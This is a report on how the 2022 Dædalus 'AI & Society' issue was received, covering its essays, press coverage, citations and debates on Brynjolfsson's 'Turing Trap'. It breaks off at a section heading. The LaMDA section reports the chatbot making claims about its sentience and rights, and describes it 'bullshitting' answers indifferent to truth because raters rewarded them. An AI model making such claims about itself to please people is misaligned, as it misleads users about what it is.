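# The reception and influence of the Dædalus "AI & Society" issue of Spring 2022

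## What the issue contained and how it described AI before ChatGPT

In April 2022 the journal *Dædalus* published "AI & Society", an open-access issue of 25 essays by 30 authors on artificial intelligence (AI) and its consequences for work, law, government and people's ideas about themselves. The guest editor, James Manyika, had just joined Google after 26 years at the consulting firm McKinsey. Several contributors discussed large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Researchers already knew these systems well, but most other people had never used one before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, on 30 November 2022. The issue is therefore a record of how a set of prominent scientists, economists, lawyers and former officials described AI shortly before the public began using such systems.

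### The journal and its 25 essays

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Massachusetts, publishes Dædalus. According to the journal, it began in 1955, became a quarterly in 1958 and gives every issue a single theme. In *From the President*, the Academy's president, David Oxtoby (2022), recalled that specialisation had made it hard for scholars in different fields to talk to each other, and that Gerald Holton, the editor in 1958, wanted "a medium through which leading scholars in all fields can address one another". The front matter of Dædalus' *AI & Society* (2022) states that the journal "publishes by invitation only". Manyika invited the writers, most of whom produced surveys and arguments for non-specialists, with little new research.

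The journal has been free to read online since January 2021. Oxtoby reported more online readers in 2021 than in the previous four years combined. The AI issue came out after this growth and so had a larger audience.

The issue contains twenty-five essays in ten groups, by Manyika's count. Oxtoby counted twenty-seven because he included Manyika's introduction and an afterword of illustrations.

| Group | Essays |
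|---|---|
| Beginnings and progress | Nigel Shadbolt on the "species" of AI; Stuart Russell on what would follow if AI succeeded |
| Building blocks, systems and applications | Jeffrey Dean on a decade of deep learning; Kevin Scott on scale and cognitive work |
| Machine vision, robots and agents | Li Fei-Fei and Ranjay Krishna on computer vision; Daniela Rus on robots; Kobi Gal and Barbara Grosz on mixed groups of people and machines |
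| Language and reasoning | Christopher Manning on language understanding; Yejin Choi on common sense; Ermira Murati on generating text and code |
| Philosophical laboratories and mirrors | Tobias Rees on GPT-3 and ideas of the human; Blaise Agüera y Arcas on whether language models understand; Michele Elam on AI, art and race |
| Inequality, justice and ethics | Iason Gabriel on distributive justice; John Tasioulas on humanistic ethics |
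| The economy and future of work | Michael Spence on income and wealth; Laura Tyson and John Zysman on jobs; Erik Brynjolfsson on the "Turing Trap" |
| Great power competition and national security | Eric Schmidt on rivalry between states; Ash Carter on the ethics of automated decisions |
| Law and public trust | Cynthia Dwork and Martha Minow on distrust; Sonia Katyal on democracy; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq on regulation |
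| Seeing rooms and governance | Diane Coyle on the use of social data; Helen Margetts on AI in public services |

In his introduction, *Getting AI Right*, Manyika (2022) says that half of the groups of essays deal with AI's development and half with society. In printed order, the first five groups hold 13 essays and the last five hold 12. The division is not strict, since Elam's essay in the first half is about whose way of being human a technology treats as universal, and much of the essay in the second half by Carter, a former US defense secretary, is about algorithms and data sets. Manyika sorted the material by three questions: where AI's development stood, what it offered and threatened, and "How much about AI is really about us?" In an interview with the Academy's Heather Struntz (2022), *A Conversation with James Manyika on "AI & Society"*, he said that the list of contributors grew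 until no more would fit, and he named several subjects that the issue still lacked.

### Putnam's question

*Dædalus* had devoted an issue to AI once before, in winter 1988. By then the field had spent years falling short of its promises, and many contributors argued over whether it was making any progress. In his contribution, "Much Ado About Not Very Much", the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked, "Why don't we wait until AI achieves something and then have an issue?"

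Putnam's argument behind the joke was that the optimists might be right, but he saw nobody with "any interesting ideas about how the topic-neutral [general] learning strategy works". A topic-neutral strategy is a way of learning any subject without a programmer first building in knowledge of it. Putnam wrote that once somebody had an idea of how to do that, it would be time for *Dædalus* to publish on AI.

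The same 1988 issue already contained a candidate, connectionism, in Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's essay on its rivalry with symbolic AI. Researchers had pursued both approaches since the 1950s. The symbolic approach was to write knowledge down in logical form and have a computer reason over it. The connectionist approach was to join simple units into a network, loosely modeled on neurons, and let the network learn from examples. The symbolic approach dominated for decades, but connectionism was reviving by the late 1980s.

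Manyika quotes Putnam at length and answers him briefly. He writes that the new issue would not go over the old debates because so much had happened since, mostly through the success of machine learning. In effect he accepts Putnam's condition and reports that it has been met. This is a good answer on the question of achievement, since by 2022 AI systems had beaten the best human players at Go and predicted the shapes of proteins, a problem that had stood for fifty years. It is a weaker answer to the argument behind Putnam's joke, because Putnam had asked for an idea of how general learning works and Manyika gives evidence that it does. Manyika also quotes a sharper reply from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1988 that AI was being accused of failing for a quarter of a century to solve problems that philosophy had failed to solve for two thousand years.

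The two issues were also produced differently. The 1988 authors met to argue in person, including at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Manyika told Struntz that he was "quite envious" of this, because his own contributors had worked through the COVID-19 pandemic and could not meet. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Summer 2026 Bulletin* (2026) calls the 1988 conversation "intimate and philosophical", with a vocabulary of brains, perception and consciousness, and describes the language of 2022 as having spread far beyond that. The comparison accompanies cover art, which *Mapping Four Decades of AI Research* (2026) explains as a computer rendering of every word in three *Dædalus* issues on AI, grouped by similarity. The artwork is a sculpture, not a measurement, but the table of contents also suggests that the language broadened.

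The third of those issues, on AI and science, appeared in winter and spring 2026. A fourth, *Artful Intelligence* (2026), followed that autumn, with eight fiction writers imagining life with AI. Rus, who had written about robots in 2022, co-edited it. The journal's first two AI issues were 34 years apart.

### What the authors had in front of them

In a note to the introduction, Manyika writes that the volume was developed in 2020 and 2021, when the best-known language models were OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA, Microsoft's MT-NLG and DeepMind's Gopher. He finished the introduction later, since it cites a paper from March 2022. The Academy published it on 13 April 2022 and updated the web version on 16 May. The updated text includes a clause, missing from the PDF of the whole issue, that credits work by Laura Weidinger and colleagues on the risks of language models.

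ChatGPT was released 231 days, or about seven and a half months, after 13 April. Manyika writes in *Introductory Notes* (2026), the introduction to the science issue, that the 2022 volume came out "six months before the launch of ChatGPT". Counting from the May update gives six and a half months. The slip is minor, and the date an essay was finished matters more for judging it, because an author who finished in 2021 was describing systems a year or more behind ChatGPT.

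Some contributors had unusual access to language models. Murati, then at OpenAI, illustrated her essay with GPT-3's output, and Agüera y Arcas, at Google, interspersed his arguments about understanding with passages from LaMDA. The issue's inside covers show pictures that a version of GPT-3 made from written prompts, including one for a happy turnip walking a dog-robot.

Manyika was impressed by the language models and judged them "still early in their development". He divided AI's problems into faults in systems already in use and abilities that AI lacked. The faults included bias, false statements and decisions that nobody could explain. The missing abilities were learning from a single example, carrying knowledge from one domain to another, and reasoning about cause and effect. He wrote that DeepMind and OpenAI mainly aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at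 least as capable as people across any kind of problem, and considered both "still a long way from AGI".

### Three statements checked in December 2026

Some of the issue's claims about the state of the technology are definite enough to test. The clearest is Manyika's statement that getting AI "to understand science and mathematics and to theorize and develop novel concepts" was among the problems that "remain grand challenges for AI". He wrote in the present tense and attached no date, so this was a description of AI in 2022. It was a fair one, since among the best examples he could cite was a 2021 paper on using AI to guide the intuition of human mathematicians.

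In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. The formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". Trying every choice for n variables takes 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time, meaning at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than zero.

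The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the new algorithm's running time is 2 to the power of some constant times n·(log log n)/√(log n). The exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive constant c, and the hypothesis is therefore false. Researchers had used the hypothesis since 1999 to derive the difficulty of many other problems. Those derivations now rest on a false premise, though their conclusions may still be true.

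OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, raises the usual worry that the software may have verified a slightly different theorem from the one intended. Stefan Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it states the result correctly, with a somewhat weaker bound that still suffices. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every input a computer could ever hold. The discovery therefore has no practical use and is pure theory, which Manyika had listed as out of reach.

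A sceptic could say this doesn't count as developing "novel concepts", because people posed the question and the AI only settled it. Fortnow notes another limit, that the method gives nothing new for problems such as the Travelling Salesman. Gasarch makes fun of the wider complaint by writing that AI, unlike most mathematicians, merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, then admits to joking. In January 2026 Gasarch had expected the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem in the field, to stay open for ten to twenty more years, but an AI proof arrived in about seven months.

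Early in 2026 Manyika had made a stronger version of his 2022 claim, writing that in mathematics AI "currently lacks the capacity for deep new insights" and served as an aid to human intuition. That judgement was out of date in well under a year, and so is the 2022 sentence, at least as it applies to finding new results in mathematics. A refuted conjecture doesn't readily settle whether an AI can found a new theory with its own questions, and it has no bearing on theorizing in biology or physics.

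Choi's statement about common sense has held up less consistently. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) described the AI of the time, writing, "Despite considerable advances in deep learning, AI systems continue to be narrow and brittle", and, near the end, "we are far from solving commonsense AI". By common sense she meant the ability to reason intuitively about everyday situations, and her example is a drawing of two monsters in a tunnel. A vision system of the time could label the monsters and the tunnel, but a person sees an angry monster chasing a frightened one, even though the artist gave both the same face.

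Choi was still hopeful. Earlier researchers had tried to write common sense down as logical rules and never got past toy problems. She proposed expressing it in natural language and having neural networks learn from that. Her group's model COMET learned from 1.3 million written facts and rules about daily life and could then handle cases that were not among them. Given a description in which Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches, it inferred that Gary might want to start a fire.

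She also reported a test of moral judgement. Delphi, a model that her group trained on 1.7 million examples of people's ethical verdicts, reached 80 to 92 percent accuracy, against 52.3 percent for GPT-3 without further training. She concluded that "massive scale alone" does not give a language model human values. The comparison was uneven because only Delphi had been trained for the task, but the conclusion has held up reasonably well. Developers did not rely on scale alone either. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training a successor of GPT-3 further on human judgements.

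The word "narrow" no longer fits. Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, rewrote the barely readable proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as an exposition when Fortnow asked for one, and it can also talk about kindling. "Brittle" still partly fits. In 2026 Manyika wrote of the "jaggedness" of current AI, citing the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum for the view that it gets superhuman results on some complex problems but still fails at elementary reasoning. Manyika gives no failure rate to compare with Choi's percentages, and the view predates the results of that autumn. Tenenbaum was also describing systems that have an ability but are unreliable at it, whereas Choi was writing about systems that lacked it.

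In the last of the three statements, Manyika reported other people's opinions. He asked whether deep learning, ever larger models and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) would be enough for more capable AI, or whether the field needed something else, such as reasoning based on logic. He answered that the community was divided, but that many believed the current approaches, along with further development of computing power and learning architectures, "have yet to reach their limits". He described opinion in 2022 carefully, passing on the forecast it contained without adopting it.

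That forecast came true, since a method that had reached its limit in 2022 would not have led to the mathematics of 2026. But it was a fairly safe forecast, because it allowed for "further evolution" of computing and architectures, so almost any later success with neural networks would count in its favour. The people who disagreed in 2022 have not been persuaded. In Manyika's survey of views in early 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic treats the power of scale as an empirical fact, while Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who once argued for scaling, sees diminishing returns and wants a new paradigm. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers language models on their own a dead end. All three were speaking before October. The refutation of a 27-year-old conjecture makes it harder to argue that returns are diminishing, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check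 the answer. It does less to answer Sutton's objection that a scientific AI must learn by acting in the world.

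## How the press and general readers responded

Few people wrote publicly about the issue as a whole. Journalists and bloggers paid more attention to the essays by Brynjolfsson and Agüera y Arcas, both of whom had posted versions online before the issue came out. In June 2022 LaMDA, the Google model that Agüera y Arcas had written about, became international news, but most of the coverage that quoted him took the quotes from a different article.

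### Notices of the whole issue

The Academy promoted the issue most. Oxtoby, its president, called it "one of the largest and most timely issues" of recent years, and the same Bulletin carried Struntz's interview with Manyika. The artist Refik Anadol, who contributed to the third of the journal's three AI issues, described all three as "landmark" in the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Recent Dædalus Issue AI & Science* (2026). This praise came from the publisher and a contributor to the journal, so it is weak evidence of what outsiders thought. The Living Library, an online digest about innovation in governance, listed the issue, but its notice repeats the Academy's description and adds no opinion.

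Wally Boston, a long-standing Dædalus subscriber who blogs about education and work, praised the issue's "all-star group of contributors" in his post *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, but admitted that some essays had held his attention more than others. The post is undated, but he called the issue the journal's most recent, so it probably dates from spring or summer 2022.

Boston chose to discuss Spence's essay on automation and incomes rather than the essays on language models. In Boston's summary, earlier machines took over physical tasks but still needed people to control them, whereas digital machines can now do some of the controlling too. Since about 2000, software has removed many routine office and factory jobs, many of which paid middle incomes. People pushed into lower-paid work then have less money to train for something better, so the inequality that automation causes also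 makes it harder for them to recover. Spence concludes that policies against inequality would help people change occupations, even if that was not their main purpose. The essay reminded Boston of *Nickel and Dimed*, in which Barbara Ehrenreich took low-wage jobs and found that many workers needed a second one to afford housing. He added that such workers would hardly have time to retrain.

He recommended the issue as a whole, writing, "I think you will find it worthwhile." He said it offered a wide range of thought-provoking articles that were free and required only time to read, though it was not a primer on AI.

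In *AI and Society*, Boston then turned to Brynjolfsson's essay on the Turing Trap to see whether Brynjolfsson's thinking had changed since *The Second Machine Age*. Boston had reviewed that book in 2014 and found it optimistic that everyone would benefit from the new technology. In the essay, Brynjolfsson warned that AI which replaces workers could leave them permanently without power. Boston accepted the warning and objected only that the essay's discussion of taxes ignored the growth of non-profit organisations and of state and local government. He ended by calling for a bipartisan review of the incentives for automation, since "there seem to be no policymakers on either side majorly concerned about AI". That was reasonable to write in 2022, but by May 2023 a US Senate committee was questioning OpenAI's chief executive about regulation.

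A web search for reviews of the whole issue found Boston's blog, the Living Library notice and the Academy's own pages, but no full review in a major newspaper or scholarly journal. The search could easily have missed a review, especially one behind a paywall or in another language. Even if there were none, that would be weak evidence about readership, because newspapers seldom review single issues of journals and anyone could follow a link to one essay without looking at the rest. The apparent lack of reviews does suggest that the issue did not attract wide public attention when it appeared.

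There was little outside comment, and the most specific criticism of the issue's coverage came from its own editor. Manyika told Struntz that it could have included more on how to govern AI itself, on countries that aren't at the forefront of the technology, and on AI's role in research. He also wanted a deeper discussion of whether current methods were sufficient and whether AGI was possible. The 2026 issue on science covered some of these topics.

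### Coverage of single essays

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab posted Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) on its website on 12 January, three months before the issue came out. A preprint from the same month was marked "Forthcoming in Dædalus, Spring 2022", but people who wrote about these early versions did not always mention the journal.

Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who blogs about innovation, discussed the essay in February 2022, calling it only "a recent article". His post is mostly a sympathetic summary of why engineers, managers and policymakers are drawn to machines that imitate people. He also cited the psychologist Alison Gopnik's observation that babies learn general knowledge from a few messy examples, while AI needs enormous amounts of data. Wladawsky-Berger doubted that anyone would ever build a machine that learned as a child does, and wrote that only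 humans would have general intelligence "for the foreseeable future". He agreed with Brynjolfsson about the danger of pursuing human-like AI but thought that fully achieving it was a long way off. The post appeared two months before the issue, so it shows interest in the essay but cannot be a response to the issue.

The most prominent coverage was David Rotman's article *How to solve AI's inequality problem*, which appeared in *MIT Technology Review* on 19 April 2022, six days after the Academy published the issue. Rotman began by observing that digital technology was changing how people lived and worked, yet productivity growth had been sluggish in many countries since at least the mid-2000s and inequality was getting worse. He drew part of his explanation from Brynjolfsson, who argued that businesses and researchers had concentrated too much on copying human abilities. Rotman also repeated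 the boldest claim in Brynjolfsson's essay, that this emphasis was the "single biggest explanation" for the rise of billionaires while average real wages fell for many Americans.

Rotman's opening gives the essay's title and Brynjolfsson's position at Stanford, but not the journal's name. The Academy reproduced that opening on its "In the News" page, so it evidently regarded the article as publicity. Rotman may have found the essay through *Dædalus*, but the essay had been online since January, and six days is a short time to plan and write a feature.

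John Yang credited the journal in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (Yang, 2022), his published notes on Manning's essay of the same name. He was new to natural language processing (the branch of AI concerned with human language) and wanted an overview of the field. He explained that he needed one because the undergraduate course he took at Berkeley in 2018 still spent most of its time on grammar and on counting short sequences of words. By 2020 the course had added newer neural networks, but it still left out foundation models, the large general-purpose models that Manning was writing about.

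Yang added his own questions to his summary. Manning contrasts the view that a word means the things it refers to with the view that its meaning lies in the contexts where people use it. Language models learn from contexts, and Yang wondered whether future ones might also learn from the things words refer to. He also questioned how researchers tested models that handle both images and text. They had compared CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on both, with ordinary vision systems on ordinary vision tasks. Yang wanted tasks that nobody could solve from the picture or the words alone. The notes are good evidence that the essay worked as an introduction for one technically minded reader. They are dated 23 June 2022 but mention Google robotics work released that October, so Yang must have written or revised them later.

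### The LaMDA affair

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began testing whether the chatbot LaMDA would produce discriminatory or hateful speech. In their conversations LaMDA produced statements about its rights and personhood, and Lemoine came to believe that it was sentient, or able to have experiences and feelings. In April 2022, the month the *Dædalus* issue appeared, he sent Google executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?"

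The Washington Post made the story public on 11 June in Nitasha Tiku's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022). Tiku reported that Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, Google's head of responsible innovation, had looked into Lemoine's claims and dismissed them. Lemoine had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoken to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy.

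Tiku tried the chatbot too and asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It said it did not. Lemoine told her that she had treated it as a robot and it had given her the answer she wanted. A sceptic could argue that it had also given Lemoine the answers he wanted.

The *Dædalus* essay *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022) had already offered an explanation for much of this behaviour. It described how human raters had judged whether sample answers were sensible and specific. When the question was about a favourite island, "Hawaii" was rated well and "I don't know" badly, even though the model had never been anywhere. Agüera y Arcas called the result "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to truth. By the same reasoning, a model trained this way will tend to name a fear when asked what it fears, whether or not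 it has any.

The essay made a case against Lemoine, but it also argued that the question of when an "it" becomes a "who" could not be answered objectively. It predicted that "for many people" neural networks would probably cross that line "in the very near future". The Post published its report on Lemoine 59 days after the essay appeared.

Press coverage could have drawn on any of three texts by Agüera y Arcas. A longer draft of *Do large language models understand us?* appeared on Medium on 16 December 2021, and the *Dædalus* essay followed in April 2022. Two days before the Post's story, *The Economist* published his separate article, *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness* (2022). It contains different conversations with LaMDA and the line "I felt the ground shift under my feet," which is not in the essay.

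Tiku quoted that line and credited it to The Economist, as did The Week's *Is it possible for AI to achieve sentience?* in its account of the affair. The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?*, an explainer on Lemoine's claim, also credited the magazine's own article. In *Nonsense on Stilts*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted and attacked the line, mistakenly calling the article an interview, and wrote that neither LaMDA nor GPT-3 was "remotely intelligent". Fortune's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022) mentioned Agüera y Arcas as one of the two people who had rejected Lemoine's evidence.

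Some of the argument was about a headline. Tiku reported that Agüera y Arcas thought neural networks "were striding toward consciousness", but his article mentions such strides only in its title. In the text, he argues that LaMDA had learned to model what people think about each other, and that consciousness may be what it is like to model oneself. He also warns that language models are "not yet reliable conversationalists".

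One article may be an exception to this pattern. In The Conversation's *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?*, two philosophers quoted LaMDA's reply when asked whether it was a philosophical zombie, a hypothetical being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience: "You'll just have to take my word for it." That exchange is not in the *Economist* article, so the philosophers must have found it elsewhere. The wording is identical in the Medium draft and in *Dædalus*, so the quotation alone doesn't show which they used.

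The draft had attracted readers months earlier. Three days after it went up, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly wrote on Twitter that Agüera y Arcas's piece was "my favorite thing I have read in a long time". The Next Web discussed it in an article on whether AI understands language, citing the Medium version. The draft was also clearer than the published essay on whether language models have experiences, the point that mattered in June. Agüera y Arcas wrote there that a language model could tell the truth about its own experience only if it had any, "which, today, it does not", a sentence absent from the *Dædalus* version.

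The LaMDA coverage therefore shows public interest in Agüera y Arcas's ideas, but little sign that reporters found them through the *Dædalus* issue. The New York Times, the Guardian and the BBC also covered the affair, and a close reading of their reports could still show that one of them used the essay.

### Readership and classroom use

The Academy's published figures cover the whole journal. Online readership jumped in 2021, before the AI issue came out, and Oxtoby's remark that teachers were assigning more of the journal's essays refers to the same period.

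The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *2022 Annual Report* (2022) is slightly more relevant because it came out that autumn. In it, Oxtoby reports that downloads had quadrupled since the journal became free to read, and attributes the increase to the end of the paywall. The increase may include the AI issue's first months, but it also covers every other issue available online. The report's list of publications includes "AI & Society" without a readership figure. Finding out whether ChatGPT led people to return to the issue would require monthly download figures for its essays from before and after the chatbot's release.

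The one hint of classroom use is a copy of Stanford's web version of Brynjolfsson's essay, with the *Dædalus* name on it, on a server at the University of Lisbon's school of economics and management. Its file name, "Text8a", looks like that of a numbered course reading, but it does not identify the course or how many students took it. The City University of New York also hosts a copy of the Post's story about Lemoine on a page for an English course taught in autumn 2022.

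## How scholars and policy bodies used the essays

### Citation counts

Citation data for the issue are incomplete. EconPapers, an online index of economics research, listed 11 citations of the preprint of Brynjolfsson's essay when it updated the page on 5 March 2026. A web search found no dated count for the *Dædalus* version or for any of the other 24 essays, so there is no way to calculate how concentrated the citations are. The citing works found mostly discuss Brynjolfsson or Agüera y Arcas, but the search started from the best-known essays and so was more likely to find citations of those.

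Even for the Turing Trap, 11 is almost certainly too low. The essay's main critics cite the journal version, and some of them write in computer science, which an economics index covers thinly. A count can also include citations that the issue couldn't have caused. *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022) quotes the essay's opening summary at length but dates from January 2022, the month of the preprint. A count for the *Dædalus* version of Agüera y Arcas's essay would miss Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer's *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), which cites the earlier Medium draft.

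Citation counts also give every citation the same weight. In his 2026 introduction, Manyika cites Dean's description of the years since 2012 as a "golden decade" for AI, and Scott on how Claude Shannon and Ray Solomonoff linked information theory to machine learning decades earlier. An index would record these as two citations, though both come from the editor who invited the essays, and would record only one for a paper devoted entirely to arguing with Brynjolfsson.

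### The argument of "The Turing Trap"

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson begins by claiming that human likeness has been the goal of AI research ever since, stated or unstated. He writes "human-like" rather than "human-level" because intelligence has many dimensions. A 1970s pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, and a chimpanzee has better short-term memory.

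A machine can replace workers if it copies what they already do, but it makes them more valuable if it lets them do something new. For example, an employer will pay more for someone with a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel.

Workers whom a machine can replace also lose bargaining power. Brynjolfsson draws here on the economics of incomplete contracts, which studies who gets to decide when a situation arises that the contract didn't foresee. People who control something indispensable can demand higher pay and a say in decisions. For most of history, the indispensable thing was the knowledge in workers' heads, which no employer could own and no single person could hold in full. Once that knowledge is in a machine, a company can own and concentrate it.

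The owners then gain wealth, and with it political power. A fully automated economy could still share its output with everyone, but people who were no longer needed would be trapped in dependence on those who controlled the technology, unable to stop them from changing the terms.

Brynjolfsson argues that three groups push the economy toward automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people have already shown that the tasks are possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into one task than to redesign a business, and labour is usually their largest cost. Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. He imagines two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The second may pay the same corporate tax, but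 it generates no payroll or income tax from workers.

In "The Turing Trap", Erik Brynjolfsson accepts that automation raises productivity, and he doesn't want to slow technology down. He favours augmentation partly because he thinks it creates more value. If the mythical craftsman Dædalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, he writes, the Greeks would have had leisure and endless clay pots, but nothing like modern living standards or health. He proposes taxing labour no more heavily than capital, supporting training, and replacing the Turing test with benchmarks for systems that do what people cannot do alone.

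Established theory supports the step from owning knowledge to having bargaining power, but the historical argument is weaker. Rotman's article presented the emphasis on copying people as the main cause of inequality, but in *Dædalus* Brynjolfsson blames "changes in technology deployment" over forty years, most of which passed before modern AI existed. As evidence that augmentation has mattered more than automation, he notes that the market value of an hour's work has grown more than tenfold since 1820. But wages could also rise if machines replaced some workers and made the rest more productive. A bulldozer, for example, raises the value of its driver and does the work of many people with shovels.

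### How automation can open up a job

In *The Turing Transformation*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) accept that AI researchers often set out to copy people, but argue that who gains depends instead on whose skills the machine copies. If those skills are rare and well paid, automating them may let many more people do the job.

In their model, a job has two tasks, and a firm needs equal amounts of both. Anyone in the model can do the second task, but only some workers have the skill for the first. To use invented numbers, suppose 10 people in 100 can do both tasks and another 50 can do only the second. Only the first 10 can hold the job until AI takes over the first task, after which all 60 can.

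Suppose also that each of the original 10 produces $100 of work a day and earns all of it because their skills are scarce, while the other 50 earn $60 a day elsewhere. With AI doing the first task, each worker can spend the whole day on the second and could support $200 of output. However, Agrawal and colleagues assume that some output is lost when one person no longer does the whole job. If half is lost, and the AI costs a fifth of what remains, $80 is left for each worker. The 50 newcomers each gain $20 a day, while the original 10 each lose $20 and no longer earn more than the others. Together, the 60 workers are $800 a day better off.

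In the model's notation, β is the share of output lost by dividing the job, c is the share of the remaining output that pays for the AI, and w is the wage available elsewhere. Firms gain from using the AI, at that wage, if

(1 − β)(1 − c) > w.

In the illustration, w is $60 out of a possible $200, or 0.3. The left side is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, so the condition holds.

The same model can also produce Brynjolfsson's trap. If nobody except the original 10 can do the second task, the AI brings in no newcomers and can only lower the pay of those 10. Agrawal and colleagues point out that pay may fall even if nobody installs the AI, because an employer can use the threat of it in negotiations.

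The hopeful result depends heavily on who gets the $80. Agrawal and colleagues give workers everything left after paying for the AI, reasoning that every worker is now scarce. If employers could hold pay at $60, the newcomers would gain nothing and the original 10 would lose $40 each. The model also assumes that six times as many workers can sell their output without lowering its price. The model is a good answer to the claim that substitution must hurt workers as a group, but it assumes that workers keep the bargaining power Brynjolfsson expects them to lose. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains.

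Agrawal and colleagues' examples are similarly mixed. London taxi drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, until phones made the same knowledge available free. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but people who had never memorised a map could now drive for a living. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and Agrawal and colleagues put the number driving for Uber at more than ten times that. These counts don't show drivers' hours or earnings. Uber also owns the dispatch system, which is the kind of concentrated control that worries Brynjolfsson.

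The better example is a study that Brynjolfsson co-wrote. An AI system suggested replies to software-support staff during calls, and the newest and least skilled workers became much more productive, while the best gained little or nothing. Agrawal and colleagues count this as automation, because the machine did what a skilled agent already does. The system narrowed the gap between workers, at least in productivity. They describe the opposite effect for computers and the internet, which fit the definition of augmentation because they did things people could not do, but mainly raised the earnings of educated workers while middle-income jobs declined.

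This second finding is harder to reconcile with Brynjolfsson's argument, because it suggests that a policy of favouring augmentation could increase inequality. Agrawal and colleagues would prefer engineers to identify the skills that earn unusually high incomes and build machines that make those skills more widely available. They say the model and examples show that this is plausible, but that it remains to be seen whether AI will work this way in practice.

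### The defence of Turing

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, objects to the distinction itself, calling it "conceptually vague, empirically undertested, and only weakly justified in light of economic history". His example is the nineteenth-century knitting frame, which let one operator make far more cloth than a craftsman could. Someone watching the operator would call this augmentation, but the frame also deprived several other workers of their livelihoods.

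Gonçalves then turns to Brynjolfsson's example of Amazon. Brynjolfsson wrote that Jeff Bezos could have put robot cashiers in bookshops, but instead reinvented the shop, with a larger selection, reviews and round-the-clock ordering. Gonçalves asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether machines in its warehouses augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. He offers no data, but his questions point to a gap in Brynjolfsson's argument, since most of the benefits Brynjolfsson lists go to customers, while his theory is about whether workers remain indispensable.

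The complaint that the distinction is "undertested" is fair, because the essay illustrates it without measuring how much of each kind of technology firms adopt. Gonçalves doesn't test it either. Brynjolfsson had already conceded much of the complaint about vagueness by writing that most technologies contain elements of both kinds and that the result depends on how people use them. For that reason, he preferred broad tax incentives to having officials pick technologies. A government can equalise taxes on work and capital without having to classify technologies.

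Gonçalves also thinks Brynjolfsson, in "The Turing Trap", blames a thought experiment for the effects of an economic system. He would question the system that concentrates the wealth from automation, and he asks why people object to automating office work when they often accept automation in factories. Brynjolfsson's tax proposals address part of this criticism, but he does attribute a large share of the responsibility to researchers' choice of target.

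No direct reply from Brynjolfsson to either set of critics was found, but he did develop the essay's call for new benchmarks. In *Position*, a paper at a major machine-learning conference, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. Most current tests leave the person out. On the website of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Andreas Haupt argues that developers improve whatever they measure, so testing models on human tasks leads to models that do human tasks. A centaur test could record how much computing power and how many minutes of human time a team used. Haupt acknowledges that studies with people cost more and are harder to reproduce.

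This makes augmentation easier to measure, which partly answers Gonçalves's objection. It doesn't answer the objection from Agrawal and colleagues, because a test of one person working with one model can show that the pair does well without showing what happens to the people whose work the pair now does.

The proposal has had some further use. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that the need for AI that works with people outweighs the difficulty of changing how researchers test it. It cites Haupt and Brynjolfsson's 2025 paper, so the essay's influence on it is indirect. Similar ideas also appear with no visible link to the essay. In August 2026, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in *Science* that evaluators ask whether working with AI empowers people. The summary from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence, *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026),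 doesn't mention Brynjolfsson, and dissatisfaction with the Turing test is much older than his essay.

### Whether language models understand

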